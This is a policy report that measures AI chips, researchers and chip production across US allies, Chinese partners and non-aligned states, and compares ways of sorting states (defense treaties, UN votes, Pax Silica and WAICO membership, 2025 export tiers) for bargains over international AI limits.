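# AI compute, researchers and chip production among US allies, Chinese partners and non-aligned states

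## What is counted, and why it matters for bargains over AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, and some researchers who worry about what stronger models could do have drafted international agreements to slow or halt their development. The two countries could not sustain a halt by themselves. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a larger founding group, the NATO states plus China, and still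 allows for outsiders with small but real capability.

So other states have to sign. If the United States or China offered them something in return, which states would matter, and what do they have that would justify the offer?

An inducement is a benefit one state offers another in return for a commitment. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions in reserve. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort the possible benefits into inputs to AI development (chips, technical training, datasets), access to finished models, and a share of the money made from AI. The choice of benefit matters when the commitment is a limit on AI. A shipment of chips appeals most to a state that wants its own AI industry, but it also adds to the capacity the agreement is meant to restrain.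 Access to a model leaves the chips with the provider, who can cut that access off, and Clare and colleagues note that a leading state may see this dependence as an advantage. They also warn that markets may spread many of the benefits anyway, and a state has little reason to accept limits in exchange for something it can already buy.

Exclusion can partly replace payment as a way to get states to join an agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a proposal in which an international body certifies states that meet safety standards, and certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A state deciding whether to join has much the same incentive whether members are promised chips or non-members are refused them.

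### Compute, researchers and chip production

An AI chip is a processor designed for the enormous numbers of simple, simultaneous calculations that AI models require. *AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, adds that these chips sacrifice speed and efficiency at other work. A data center is a building that houses chips, often many thousands, along with their power, cooling and cabling. The chips there are used for training and inference. Training creates a model by running it over a huge body of data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. A leading developer needs a lot of computing capacity for both. OpenAI split its 2025 capacity about evenly between inference and R&D, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*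 (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware.

Compute, the computing capacity of AI chips, is the input analysts count most often, because AI's growth has depended heavily on it. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 27% from faster chips and 33% from longer training runs. About two thirds of the growth therefore required obtaining more or better hardware.

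This report counts both researchers and hardware because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. For the same reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict certain research as well as large training runs. Nobody can usefully count algorithms by country, so the report counts the people who might find them instead. This proxy is weakening as researchers use AI more. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had been doubling roughly every month. If AI systems take over more of the research, compute will substitute for some of the people.

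Chip production matters because new chips soon outweigh the existing stock. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If growth is steady at that rate, about 60% of all the capacity ever sold dates from the most recent twelve months. A state that owned plenty of chips but lost its supply of new ones would see its share of the world total fall by more than half in a year. A state that makes an essential part of the chip, or of the machines that make the chip, has some influence over everyone else's future capacity even if it runs few data centers itself. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), nearly the whole supply passes through one manufacturer, TSMC, mostly in Taiwan.

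### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ enormously in speed, so a bare count of them means little. The common remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses any chip's rated speed as a number of Nvidia H100s, the flagship AI chip of 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the speed at which a chip can, on paper, operate on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI work. For the H100 that speed is 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or 1,979 trillion operations a second. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition.)

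$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{rated 8-bit speed of one chip}}{1{,}979\ \text{teraFLOP/s}}$$

Epoch AI estimates, for example, that the data center Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Each chip is rated at 1,299 teraFLOP/s, or 0.656 of an H100, so the total is about 459,000 H100e. Epoch AI's own figure is 470,000, presumably because the chip count is rounded.

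The conversion to H100e is exact arithmetic, but the chip count is often uncertain. In late December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gave the same campus about 300,000 H100e. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, expected a million Trainium2 chips to be online there by January 9, 2026, or about 656,000 H100e. The estimates differ by roughly a factor of two, even though this is one of the most closely watched data centers in the world. Some of the gap probably reflects the lag between buying chips and switching them on.

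Even a perfect count would leave out a lot, most clearly memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fit under American export limits, and each one counts as only 0.15 H100e. But it has high memory bandwidth, meaning that data moves quickly between its memory and processor, and inference depends heavily on that. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that an H20 may beat an H100 at serving models. By that standard, the roughly 1.5 million H20s that Chinese buyers obtained before April 2025 were worth far more than the 224,000 H100e they add to the tally.

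Networking matters as well, since most serious work runs on many chips at once. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) measured how many AI coding agents a system could serve at once per megawatt of power, and found a noticeable advantage for designs that join a rack of chips into one machine. H100e barely reflects this sort of improvement. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times.

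The computing power a chip delivers also depends on its software and its utilization (the share of its rated speed that it reaches in practice). Epoch AI assumes 30% of the rated speed when it estimates what a large site can do in training. Chips with immature software may do worse, and ChinaTalk treats how well Huawei's chips meet their specifications as an open question.

The H100e is also defined in more than one way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) divides each chip's speed in the most compact format it supports, down to 8 bits, by the H100's 8-bit speed. As of March 2025, the American systems in its dataset totaled 850,000 H100e and the Chinese ones 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one. The raw speeds printed beside those totals, apparently for 16-bit numbers, give a ratio of less than five to one, probably because many of the Chinese systems used chips with no faster 8-bit mode.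 The H100e is a decent guide to training capacity when the chips are similar, but a poor one for comparing countries that run different hardware.

### Frontier-relevant compute

Most of the world's AI compute is never used to train frontier models, and much of it couldn't be. Frontier-relevant compute is compute on a large enough scale to train, or widely serve, a model close to the strongest in existence. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 30% utilization, one H100e performs about 5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so a run of that size would take roughly 100,000 H100e for 100 days.

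That figure is already old. Grok 4 was at the top of the known range in December 2025, developers seldom disclose what they use, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. A run on that trend at the end of 2026 would need about half a million H100e. Serving a popular model takes a comparable amount. The five leading developers each used between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100e for all purposes at the end of 2025. Frontier-relevant compute probably now begins in the low hundreds of thousands of H100e, and any fixed threshold will probably be out of date within a year.

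The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses a far smaller number, and would prohibit any concentration of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. That much compute cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 30% utilization, it would need more than three years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most the draft would allow for a training run. A great many states matter for catching cheating, which is the purpose of the limit, but far fewer hold enough compute to change who builds the strongest models.

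Many small holders of compute mostly cannot pool it to train a model. Clusters that train one model together each process part of the data, work out how the parameters should change, and have to exchange those corrections before the next step. Epoch AI calculates that for a model with 671 billion parameters, trained on computers with ordinary home connections, each exchange would take about eight days and the full run about 5,000 years. Business connections of 10 gigabits a second would cut the full run to roughly 30 years.

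Engineers have found ways to train with less bandwidth. One method, DiLoCo, lets each cluster work alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges, with a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of clusters, though, and Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 of them would need about six times as much computation as a single site for the same result. As of December 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. Epoch AI thinks internet training at frontier scale is technically feasible, but doubts that anyone will gather enough scattered chips to do it this decade.

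Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a single training run across 23 American sites on a 4,800-kilometer loop of dedicated fiber. The network would cost about $410 million and add less than 1% to the cost of constructing the data centers. Several states with big data centers, unlike a thousand university clusters, could in principle do the same if they trusted one another enough to lay the cable and share the model.

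Inference is easier than training to spread across separate clusters. Each request needs only one copy of the model, and the copies don't need to exchange data, so a thousand clusters that can each hold a copy can serve a thousand sets of users, though perhaps less efficiently than the newest racks. Training can also be partly spread out, because a growing part of it consists of having a model generate many attempts at a problem and learning from the best. In the INTELLECT-2 project, more than 800 separate machines generated the attempts.

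### Host, owner and user

An American cloud company might build a data center in Malaysia, fill it with 40,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and rent all of it to a Chinese AI developer. At 2.53 H100e per chip, the site would hold about 101,000 H100e. Malaysia would be the host, the state where the chips are located, while the American company would be the owner and the Chinese developer the user. A dataset could correctly count all 101,000 under Malaysia by location, the United States by ownership or China by use.

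The law doesn't settle which country a data centre belongs to either. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, explain that a state may claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its nationals abroad, including companies. Malaysia, under the territorial principle, and the United States, under the nationality principle, could both claim jurisdiction over an American company's data centre in Malaysia. Which claim leads to real control depends on enforcement power, existing agreements and whether the company cooperates. Their data cover operators, the companies that run a site or provide its cloud services, which are often but not always the owners. American companies operated 48%, by investment value, of the 775 projects outside the United States catalogued by late 2024.

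The distinction matters for a bargain because each party can do different things. Malaysia can admit inspectors, refuse permits or shut the site, but it can't easily take the chips and train its own model. The American company can stop renting to the Chinese developer, and Washington can try to make it do so without offering Malaysia anything. The Chinese developer can look for another provider. These arrangements are common enough to matter. Of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk attributed to China in 2026, about a million were in other countries.

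To work out what an offer could achieve, an analyst first sorts states by their ties to the United States and China. A network is the set of states tied to one of these two countries by a stated measure, such as a treaty, votes at the United Nations or membership of a grouping. States in neither network are non-aligned, so the list of non-aligned states depends on the measure used. The analyst then counts each state's compute, researchers and chip production, and dates every figure.

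Combining the counts shows which states are capable, meaning that their compute, researchers or place in chip production could affect who builds frontier AI. But it can also introduce errors. Researchers and H100e have no common unit, so any single score for a state depends on an unstated judgment about how to weight them. And adding the chips that Malaysia hosts to the chips that American companies own would count American-owned chips in Malaysia twice.

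The remaining step is to estimate reachable compute, which is the compute a third state could commit or withhold in response to an offer from the United States or China. In this example, Malaysia's reachable compute is close to 101,000 H100e if its government would really close the site, and close to zero otherwise.

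## Sorting states by treaties, votes and membership of AI groupings

Malaysia has no defense treaty with the United States or China. In the UN General Assembly, it votes more like China than like the United States. In July 2026 it helped found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and hosts in Shanghai. Yet in January 2025 American export officials put Malaysia in the same category as Israel and Poland. An analyst could classify Malaysia as a Chinese partner or as non-aligned, depending on which of these facts they use to sort states.

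Records of treaties, votes and membership of AI groupings each cover most of the world, so any of them can be used to sort states. But scholars and officials compiled these records for different purposes, and the resulting networks overlap less than one might expect.

### Defense treaties

The most familiar rule counts a state as an ally if a treaty obliges one of the two powers to help defend it. The usual source is the ATOP dataset, which Leeds, Ritter, Mitchell and colleagues (2002) introduced in *Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions, 1815–1944*. ATOP's coders read the text of each agreement and record which of five promises the parties made:

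- defense: to help a partner that comes under attack
- offense: to fight alongside a partner even when nobody has attacked it
- neutrality: to stay out of a partner's war
- nonaggression: to refrain from attacking one another
- consultation: to confer in a crisis that could lead to war

One treaty can contain several of these promises. Version 5.1 of the dataset records a yes or no on each promise for every pair of states in every year from 1815 to 2018.

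If a defense promise is the only test, the United States has 36 allies before counting the Rio Treaty. The North Atlantic Treaty covers 31 of them, separate treaties cover Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Australia, and the Manila Pact of 1954 covers Thailand. New Zealand is not counted because Washington suspended its obligations to New Zealand in 1986, under the same treaty that covers Australia. The Rio Treaty of 1947, whose parties in the Americas agree to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, adds Brazil, Argentina, Chile and over a dozen more.

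Brazil is a party to the Rio Treaty, but few people would call it an American ally in a dispute over AI. Analysts who want a sensible list of allies therefore tend to leave the treaty out. That is reasonable, but the choice rests on their own view of which states are aligned, not on the treaty's text.

By the same rule, China has one ally, North Korea, under a 1961 treaty. China's 2001 treaty with Russia promises nonaggression and consultation but does not oblige either side to fight for the other. Because Chinese governments have declared since the early 1980s that they will not join alliances, they sign "partnerships" of various grades instead. The number of China's treaty allies therefore reflects how it writes its agreements and gives little indication of which states would take its side.

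Loosening the rule to count nonaggression promises would make the United States and China allies, because both have joined the 1976 Treaty of Amity and Cooperation in Southeast Asia, whose parties renounce force against each other. Another option is to sort states by membership of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic forum with its secretariat in Beijing. It has no defense clause, and its ten members include Russia, Iran and Kazakhstan, but also India and Pakistan. The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia are dialogue partners.

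The 2018 cutoff causes further errors because it excludes Finland and Sweden's entry into NATO in 2023 and 2024. It also excludes several newer commitments in the Gulf that are hard to code. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia and Pakistan agreed to treat aggression against either as aggression against both. In October the American president declared by executive order that the United States would regard an attack on Qatar as a threat to its own security, but any later president can revoke the order. In November Saudi Arabia and the United States signed a Strategic Defense Agreement, which the White House announced without describing a mutual-defense pledge.

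The strict rule's most serious error is listing Taiwan as non-aligned. It does so because Taiwan's defense treaty with the United States ended at the start of 1980, and the Taiwan Relations Act provides for American arms sales but does not commit the United States to fight for the island. Yet most AI chips come from Taiwan, and it relies on the United States for its security more than almost any treaty ally does.

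Even a correctly coded treaty shows only what its members promised each other about war. The Netherlands has been in NATO since 1949 but has quarreled with the United States over the sale of Dutch chipmaking machines to China.

### Votes in the General Assembly

UN votes could give a finer measure, since nearly every state casts dozens a year and can vote yes, no or abstain. The simplest score is the share of votes on which two states did the same thing, but this score also depends on the agenda. If the General Assembly spends a year on disputes that isolate the United States, every other state's agreement with the United States falls, even if no government has changed its position.

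Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, separate the two effects. They assume that each state *i* has a position on a line in year *t*, its ideal point $\theta_{it}$, and that this position affects how it votes on each resolution *v*:

$$\Pr(\text{yes}) = \Phi(\gamma_{1v} - \beta_v\theta_{it})$$

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \Phi(\gamma_{2v} - \beta_v\theta_{it}) - \Phi(\gamma_{1v} - \beta_v\theta_{it})$$

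$$\Pr(\text{no}) = 1 - \Phi(\gamma_{2v} - \beta_v\theta_{it})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, $\Phi(0)$ is 0.5 and $\Phi(1)$ is about 0.84. The two cutpoints, $\gamma_{1v}$ and the larger $\gamma_{2v}$, mark where states switch from support to abstention and from abstention to opposition. The weight $\beta_v$ measures how much the vote depends on states' positions on the line. If it is near zero, states split over that resolution for some other reason.

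An invented example shows why this is better than raw agreement. One state is at 1 and another is at −0.5, and $\beta_v$ is 1 throughout. On a contentious resolution with cutpoints at 0 and 0.5, the state at 1 votes no with probability 0.69 and the state at −0.5 votes yes with the same probability, so they cast the same vote only about 24% of the time. On an easy resolution with cutpoints at 2 and 2.5, both will probably vote yes, and they agree about 84% of the time. If the agenda shifted from contentious resolutions to easy ones, their agreement score would more than triple even though neither state's position had changed.

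Estimating positions from real votes requires something that stays fixed from year to year. The Assembly votes on many of the same texts repeatedly, and Bailey and colleagues hold $\beta_v$ and the cutpoints constant across these repeats. When a state changes its vote on an unchanged text, the model therefore treats this as a change in the state's position.

In the published estimates, the United States is at one extreme, with Israel nearby. Japan and the European allies are on the same side but much closer to the middle, and China is on the other side with most developing countries. India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Brazil and Kazakhstan are all closer to China than to the United States. The estimates partly reflect an old division between rich and poor countries over development, decolonization and the Palestinians, which may have little to do with whose chips a government wants to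 buy.

Recent American votes have made the measure harder to use. On February 24, 2025, the Assembly adopted a European-backed resolution on Russia's war in Ukraine by 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions. Japan and most of Europe voted yes, China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted no. A model that places states on a single line cannot represent this vote well. It can treat the resolution as uninformative or move the United States toward Russia, and neither describes what happened. The next month, only Israel and Argentina joined the United States in voting against an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence. Such votes move the estimated US position further from the center.

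An ally can then appear to drift toward China even though its own position hasn't changed. Suppose an ally is at 1, China at −1 and the United States at 2.5. The ally is 1.5 from the United States and 2 from China. If the United States moves to 3.5, the ally's distance from it grows to 2.5, and a rule that assigns each state to the nearer power would group the ally with China. A safer method is to track each state's own position over time, or to measure its distance from the US position in a fixed year.

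The UN General Assembly adopted its main AI resolutions without a vote, so they can't be used to sort states. These were an American text on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024, a Chinese text on capacity-building in July 2024, and a plan for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025. The Assembly did vote in February 2026, when it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, so sorting states by this vote would group only Paraguay with the United States.

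Resolutions on autonomous weapons divide states more evenly, though not by their usual alignments. In December 2023, 152 states backed one, including the United States and Japan. India and Russia voted against it, while China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE abstained. By November 2025 the United States had changed sides, joining Russia in voting against a successor text in committee. Taiwan has no UN seat and therefore no voting record to score.

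### Pax Silica and WAICO

Membership of an AI grouping is the most direct evidence of alignment, because governments joined these bodies with AI in mind. The two relevant groupings are Pax Silica and WAICO. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. China's premier proposed WAICO in July 2025, and its founders signed the agreement a year later.

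Except for WAICO, the names below come from announcements by the US State Department and the joining governments. The WAICO names come from the annex to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

| Grouping and date of signing | States |
|---|---|
| Pax Silica, December 2025 (7) | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
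| Pax Silica, January to May 2026 (7) | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, UAE |
| Pax Silica, June 2026 (11, plus the EU) | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal |
| Pax Silica, July 31, 2026 (1) | Italy |
| WAICO, July 16, 2026 (29) | Algeria, Belarus, Brazil, Cambodia, Cameroon, China, Congo (Brazzaville), Cuba, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Lesotho, Malaysia, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Venezuela, Zambia |
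| WAICO, July 30–31, 2026 (8) | Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam |

Listing Pax Silica's members by name gives 26 states and the European Union. Published totals are lower and differ from one another, mostly because they date from different days. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gave 22 during the June summit, before El Salvador, Paraguay and Portugal had signed. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, gives 25 by August, which matches the list of states if Italy is left out. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

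Some of the confusion comes from Taiwan, which took part in the first summit but did not sign the declaration there. In January 2026 it endorsed the declaration in a separate joint statement with the United States, through the unofficial offices that the two use in place of embassies. Canada and Estonia appear as observers. The EU is also hard to classify. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records a signature on behalf of the whole Union, but only seven member states have signed for themselves. A dataset could defensibly code the other twenty, including France, Spain and Poland, as either signatories or non-signatories.

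Counting the signatories of a second document from the June summit can inflate the American list. Thirty-five countries signed this statement on AI opportunity, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Signing it did not make a country a member of Pax Silica. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* names three Gulf signatories, with Saudi Arabia not among them. One of the three, Bahrain, had not signed the Pax Silica declaration.

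The eight later names on WAICO's member list bring it to 37 and match an official notice reposted in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On November 9 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman put the number of founding members at 38, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. He did not name the additional member, and he called all 38 "founding" members, whereas SESEC uses that term only for the first 29.

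#### What a signature commits a state to

On paper, WAICO is the more substantial of the two. Its founding treaty creates an independent intergovernmental organization, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). A Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. States must ratify the agreement after signing it, and China was the first to ratify, in November 2026. Until a signatory ratifies, it has little obligation beyond the general duty in treaty law not to defeat the agreement's purpose.

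Joining WAICO commits a state to little, however. SESEC lists its three priorities as building AI capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with countries that want it, and supporting the UN's work. None of these obliges a member to buy Chinese chips, stay out of an American grouping or limit its own AI development. WAICO is also open to any state. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that analysts see it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the G7. A government might join for that reason without meaning to side with Beijing.

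Pax Silica is not based on a treaty. Ng (2025) noted at the launch, in *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, that the declaration is non-binding. Bean lists its non-binding status among the criticisms of the grouping, along with its lack of focus and the absence of Canada and Mexico.

In November 2026 ten of the members signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology from unauthorized transfer and misuse. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Signing it is probably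 a better guide than membership to which governments will coordinate with Washington on the technology itself. But Germany and the Netherlands are not among the ten, so not signing is weak evidence that a government is distant from Washington.

#### The overlap

Only Kazakhstan is among both the 26 Pax Silica states and the 37 identified WAICO members. If each group were drawn at random from the UN's 193 members, about five states would be in both (26 × 37 ÷ 193), so the groupings do sort states to some extent. But most UN members are in neither group (131, or 111 if the EU's signature covers all its members).

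Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in late June 2026 and the WAICO agreement on July 16, and neither text barred it from signing both. On July 17 its president told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Washington may try to change that. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the United States was preparing to tell more than ten countries to choose, and to warn that those joining China's framework would lose their place in Pax Silica. *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, relays that report in an article on Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica that China had invited to join WAICO. If the United States carries out the threat, Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration, will be more exclusive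 than a treaty, and membership will be a much better indicator of alignment than it is now.

In September, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that comparing individual initiatives one to one is "less meaningful" than looking at a country's whole relationship with each partner. The government was then still considering the invitation. Some later membership lists include Singapore in WAICO, and if Singapore is the unnamed thirty-eighth member, the overlap has risen to two.

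In Southeast Asia, older alliances and disputes poorly predict which AI grouping, if any, a state joins. The Philippines, an American treaty ally, signed the Pax Silica declaration. Thailand, also a treaty ally, joined neither Pax Silica nor WAICO. Vietnam, which has a maritime dispute with China, joined WAICO within two weeks of its founding.

### The export tiers of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that sorted every country by how freely it could receive advanced AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, and the limits never took effect. The lists are still useful because they show which governments American officials trusted with large numbers of chips.

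Commentators soon spoke of three tiers. The top tier was 18 partners that could import chips with few limits: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bottom tier was China, Russia, Iran and other states under American arms embargoes, and exports to them faced a presumption of denial. All other countries were in the middle tier and faced a cap on chip imports.

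The rule expressed the cap in total processing performance, a chip's rated speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, its 8-bit speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s times eight. Each middle-tier country could receive 790 million through 2027:

$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 50{,}000\ \text{H100e}$$

A government that signed a suitable agreement with Washington could double its cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100e per company per year didn't count toward it.

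The rule also distinguished between the country hosting compute and the company owning it, and Washington trusted authorized American owners much more than middle-tier hosts. A large American cloud company with a special authorization could build in a middle-tier country outside the national cap, as long as it kept no more than 7% of its total AI compute in any one such country. Malaysia could therefore have hosted far more American-owned compute than Malaysian companies could have bought.

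The tiers are an imperfect measure of alignment. Nineteen of the 31 NATO partners were in the middle tier, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states. Ireland, which is militarily neutral, was in the top tier. Officials were judging the risk that chips would leak to China or other rivals, so a close ally with weak export controls could rank below a neutral state with strong ones.

The middle tier was also too broad to reveal much about the states in it. Since October 2023 the United States had required licenses for advanced AI chips going to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan, but not for those going to India, Malaysia or Brazil. The new rule put all six in that tier. It also reflected one administration's judgment in a single month. The next administration has preferred to negotiate with governments individually, and announced large chip deals in the Gulf within days of dropping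 the rule. China has published no comparable list, so the tiers place states only in relation to the United States.

### Eight states under four measures

The table applies each rule as strictly as its source allows. It shows each state's position as of late November 2026, except for the tiers, which date from 2025. For UN votes, it lists the United States or China, whichever has the closer published ideal point, except for Japan, where recent movement in the US ideal point makes this rule unreliable.

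| State | Defense treaty | UN votes | AI grouping | 2025 tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | US ally | Western side, well short of the US | Pax Silica | Top |
| India | Neither | Nearer China | Pax Silica | Middle |
| UAE | Neither | Nearer China | Pax Silica | Middle |
| Saudi Arabia | Neither | Nearer China | Neither | Middle |
| Malaysia | Neither | Nearer China | WAICO | Middle |
| Brazil | US ally (Rio Treaty) | Nearer China | WAICO | Middle |
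| Kazakhstan | Neither; allied with Russia | Nearer China | Both | Middle |
| Taiwan | Neither; US treaty ended in 1980 | No vote | No signature; separate statement with the US | Top |

Japan is the only one of the eight states that falls in the same network by every measure. Brazil moves the most. It is an American ally by treaty, but it votes closer to China, helped found China's grouping, and has its purchases capped under the export rule. India and the UAE look non-aligned or Chinese-leaning on other measures, but on AI they are among the ten states closest to Washington's project. Saudi Arabia can't be sorted under the strict rules, though its new defense agreement and its interest in American chips both suggest that it leans toward the United States.

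The set of non-aligned states changes just as much. It contains six of the eight states when they are sorted by treaty, but only Saudi Arabia when they are sorted by membership, plus Taiwan if only signatures count. Kazakhstan belongs to both groupings, and calling it non-aligned for that reason would put it with states that have no tie to either power, even though it has a formal tie to each.

These eight are hard cases, and a fair test should also include easy ones. The full Pax Silica list matches the treaty rule fairly well. Of the 25 signatories other than the United States, 19 have an American defense treaty, or 13 if the Rio Treaty is not counted. The exceptions are India, Israel, Kazakhstan, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE, several of which matter more to AI than most of the allies. The list matches the export tiers less well, since 15 of the same 25 were in the capped middle tier eighteen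 months or less before they signed. On the Chinese side, no WAICO member had been in the top tier, but only about a quarter had been in the bottom one.

A single label works well enough for Britain or Belarus. It fails most often for states with ties to both powers, and those are the states whose choices an offer might change. Averaging the measures into a score would put Brazil somewhere in the middle and hide the fact that it has an old defense commitment from one power and a new AI partnership with the other.

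Membership of President Trump's Board of Peace, an American-led body outside AI, barely predicted which AI grouping a state would choose, if it chose one. The board named 26 founding members in January 2026, according to a list in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. By the end of July, seven of them had joined WAICO (Belarus, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam) and six had signed the Pax Silica declaration (Argentina, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Paraguay, Qatar and the UAE). Governments seem to make these decisions one at a time, much as the Singaporean ministry described.

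It is more defensible to record each state's ties to the United States and to China separately for each issue. Kazakhstan would then have AI ties to both and defense ties to neither. The measure should also match what is being offered. If the United States offers protection, existing treaties show which states already have it and would gain little. For chips, the 2025 tiers and later licensing decisions are more relevant because they show which states faced limits that Washington could lift. UN votes mainly help guess how a state would vote on a UN proposal, and would be a poor basis for predicting what it will do with a data center.

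Some tasks, such as adding up the compute in each network, require a single list. Membership of Pax Silica and WAICO is probably the best basis for one in late 2026, because it is recent and concerns AI directly. But both groupings' membership lists are less than a year old and still growing, so any total based on them should come with a second version that counts India, the UAE, Brazil, Malaysia and Kazakhstan as non-aligned. If the two totals differ greatly, the result depends more on how these five states are classified than on how many chips each state has.

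## Counting AI chips by country

Few governments know how many AI chips are on their own territory, let alone in other countries. Companies own most of the chips and choose what to disclose, so researchers estimate the numbers from press releases, satellite images, customs records and the catalogs of cloud companies. Global estimates based on public reports and those based on customs records both put about three quarters of AI compute in the United States. They disagree more about China and give little detail on most other countries.

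### Publicly reported clusters

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues tried to list every publicly reported large AI cluster, a group of chips that can train one model together. They ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, and also searched country by country. A language model read more than 20,000 web pages and extracted about 2,500 possible systems, which the researchers then checked. They added systems from the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners enter voluntarily, and from Epoch AI's records of notable AI models. Two analysts searched for Chinese systems in Chinese. The team keeps the details of that search private because Chinese web pages cited in earlier reports have sometimes disappeared or been replaced by malware.

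A system qualified if it was on a single campus and, when it started up, had at least 1% of the computing power of the world's leading system. The threshold was about 2,000 H100e in March 2025, and it rises as the leading system grows. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it stood at 300,000 H100e in June 2025. On that trend the threshold would now be above 15,000 H100e, so a new cluster of 10,000 H100s would not qualify even if it were the largest in its country.

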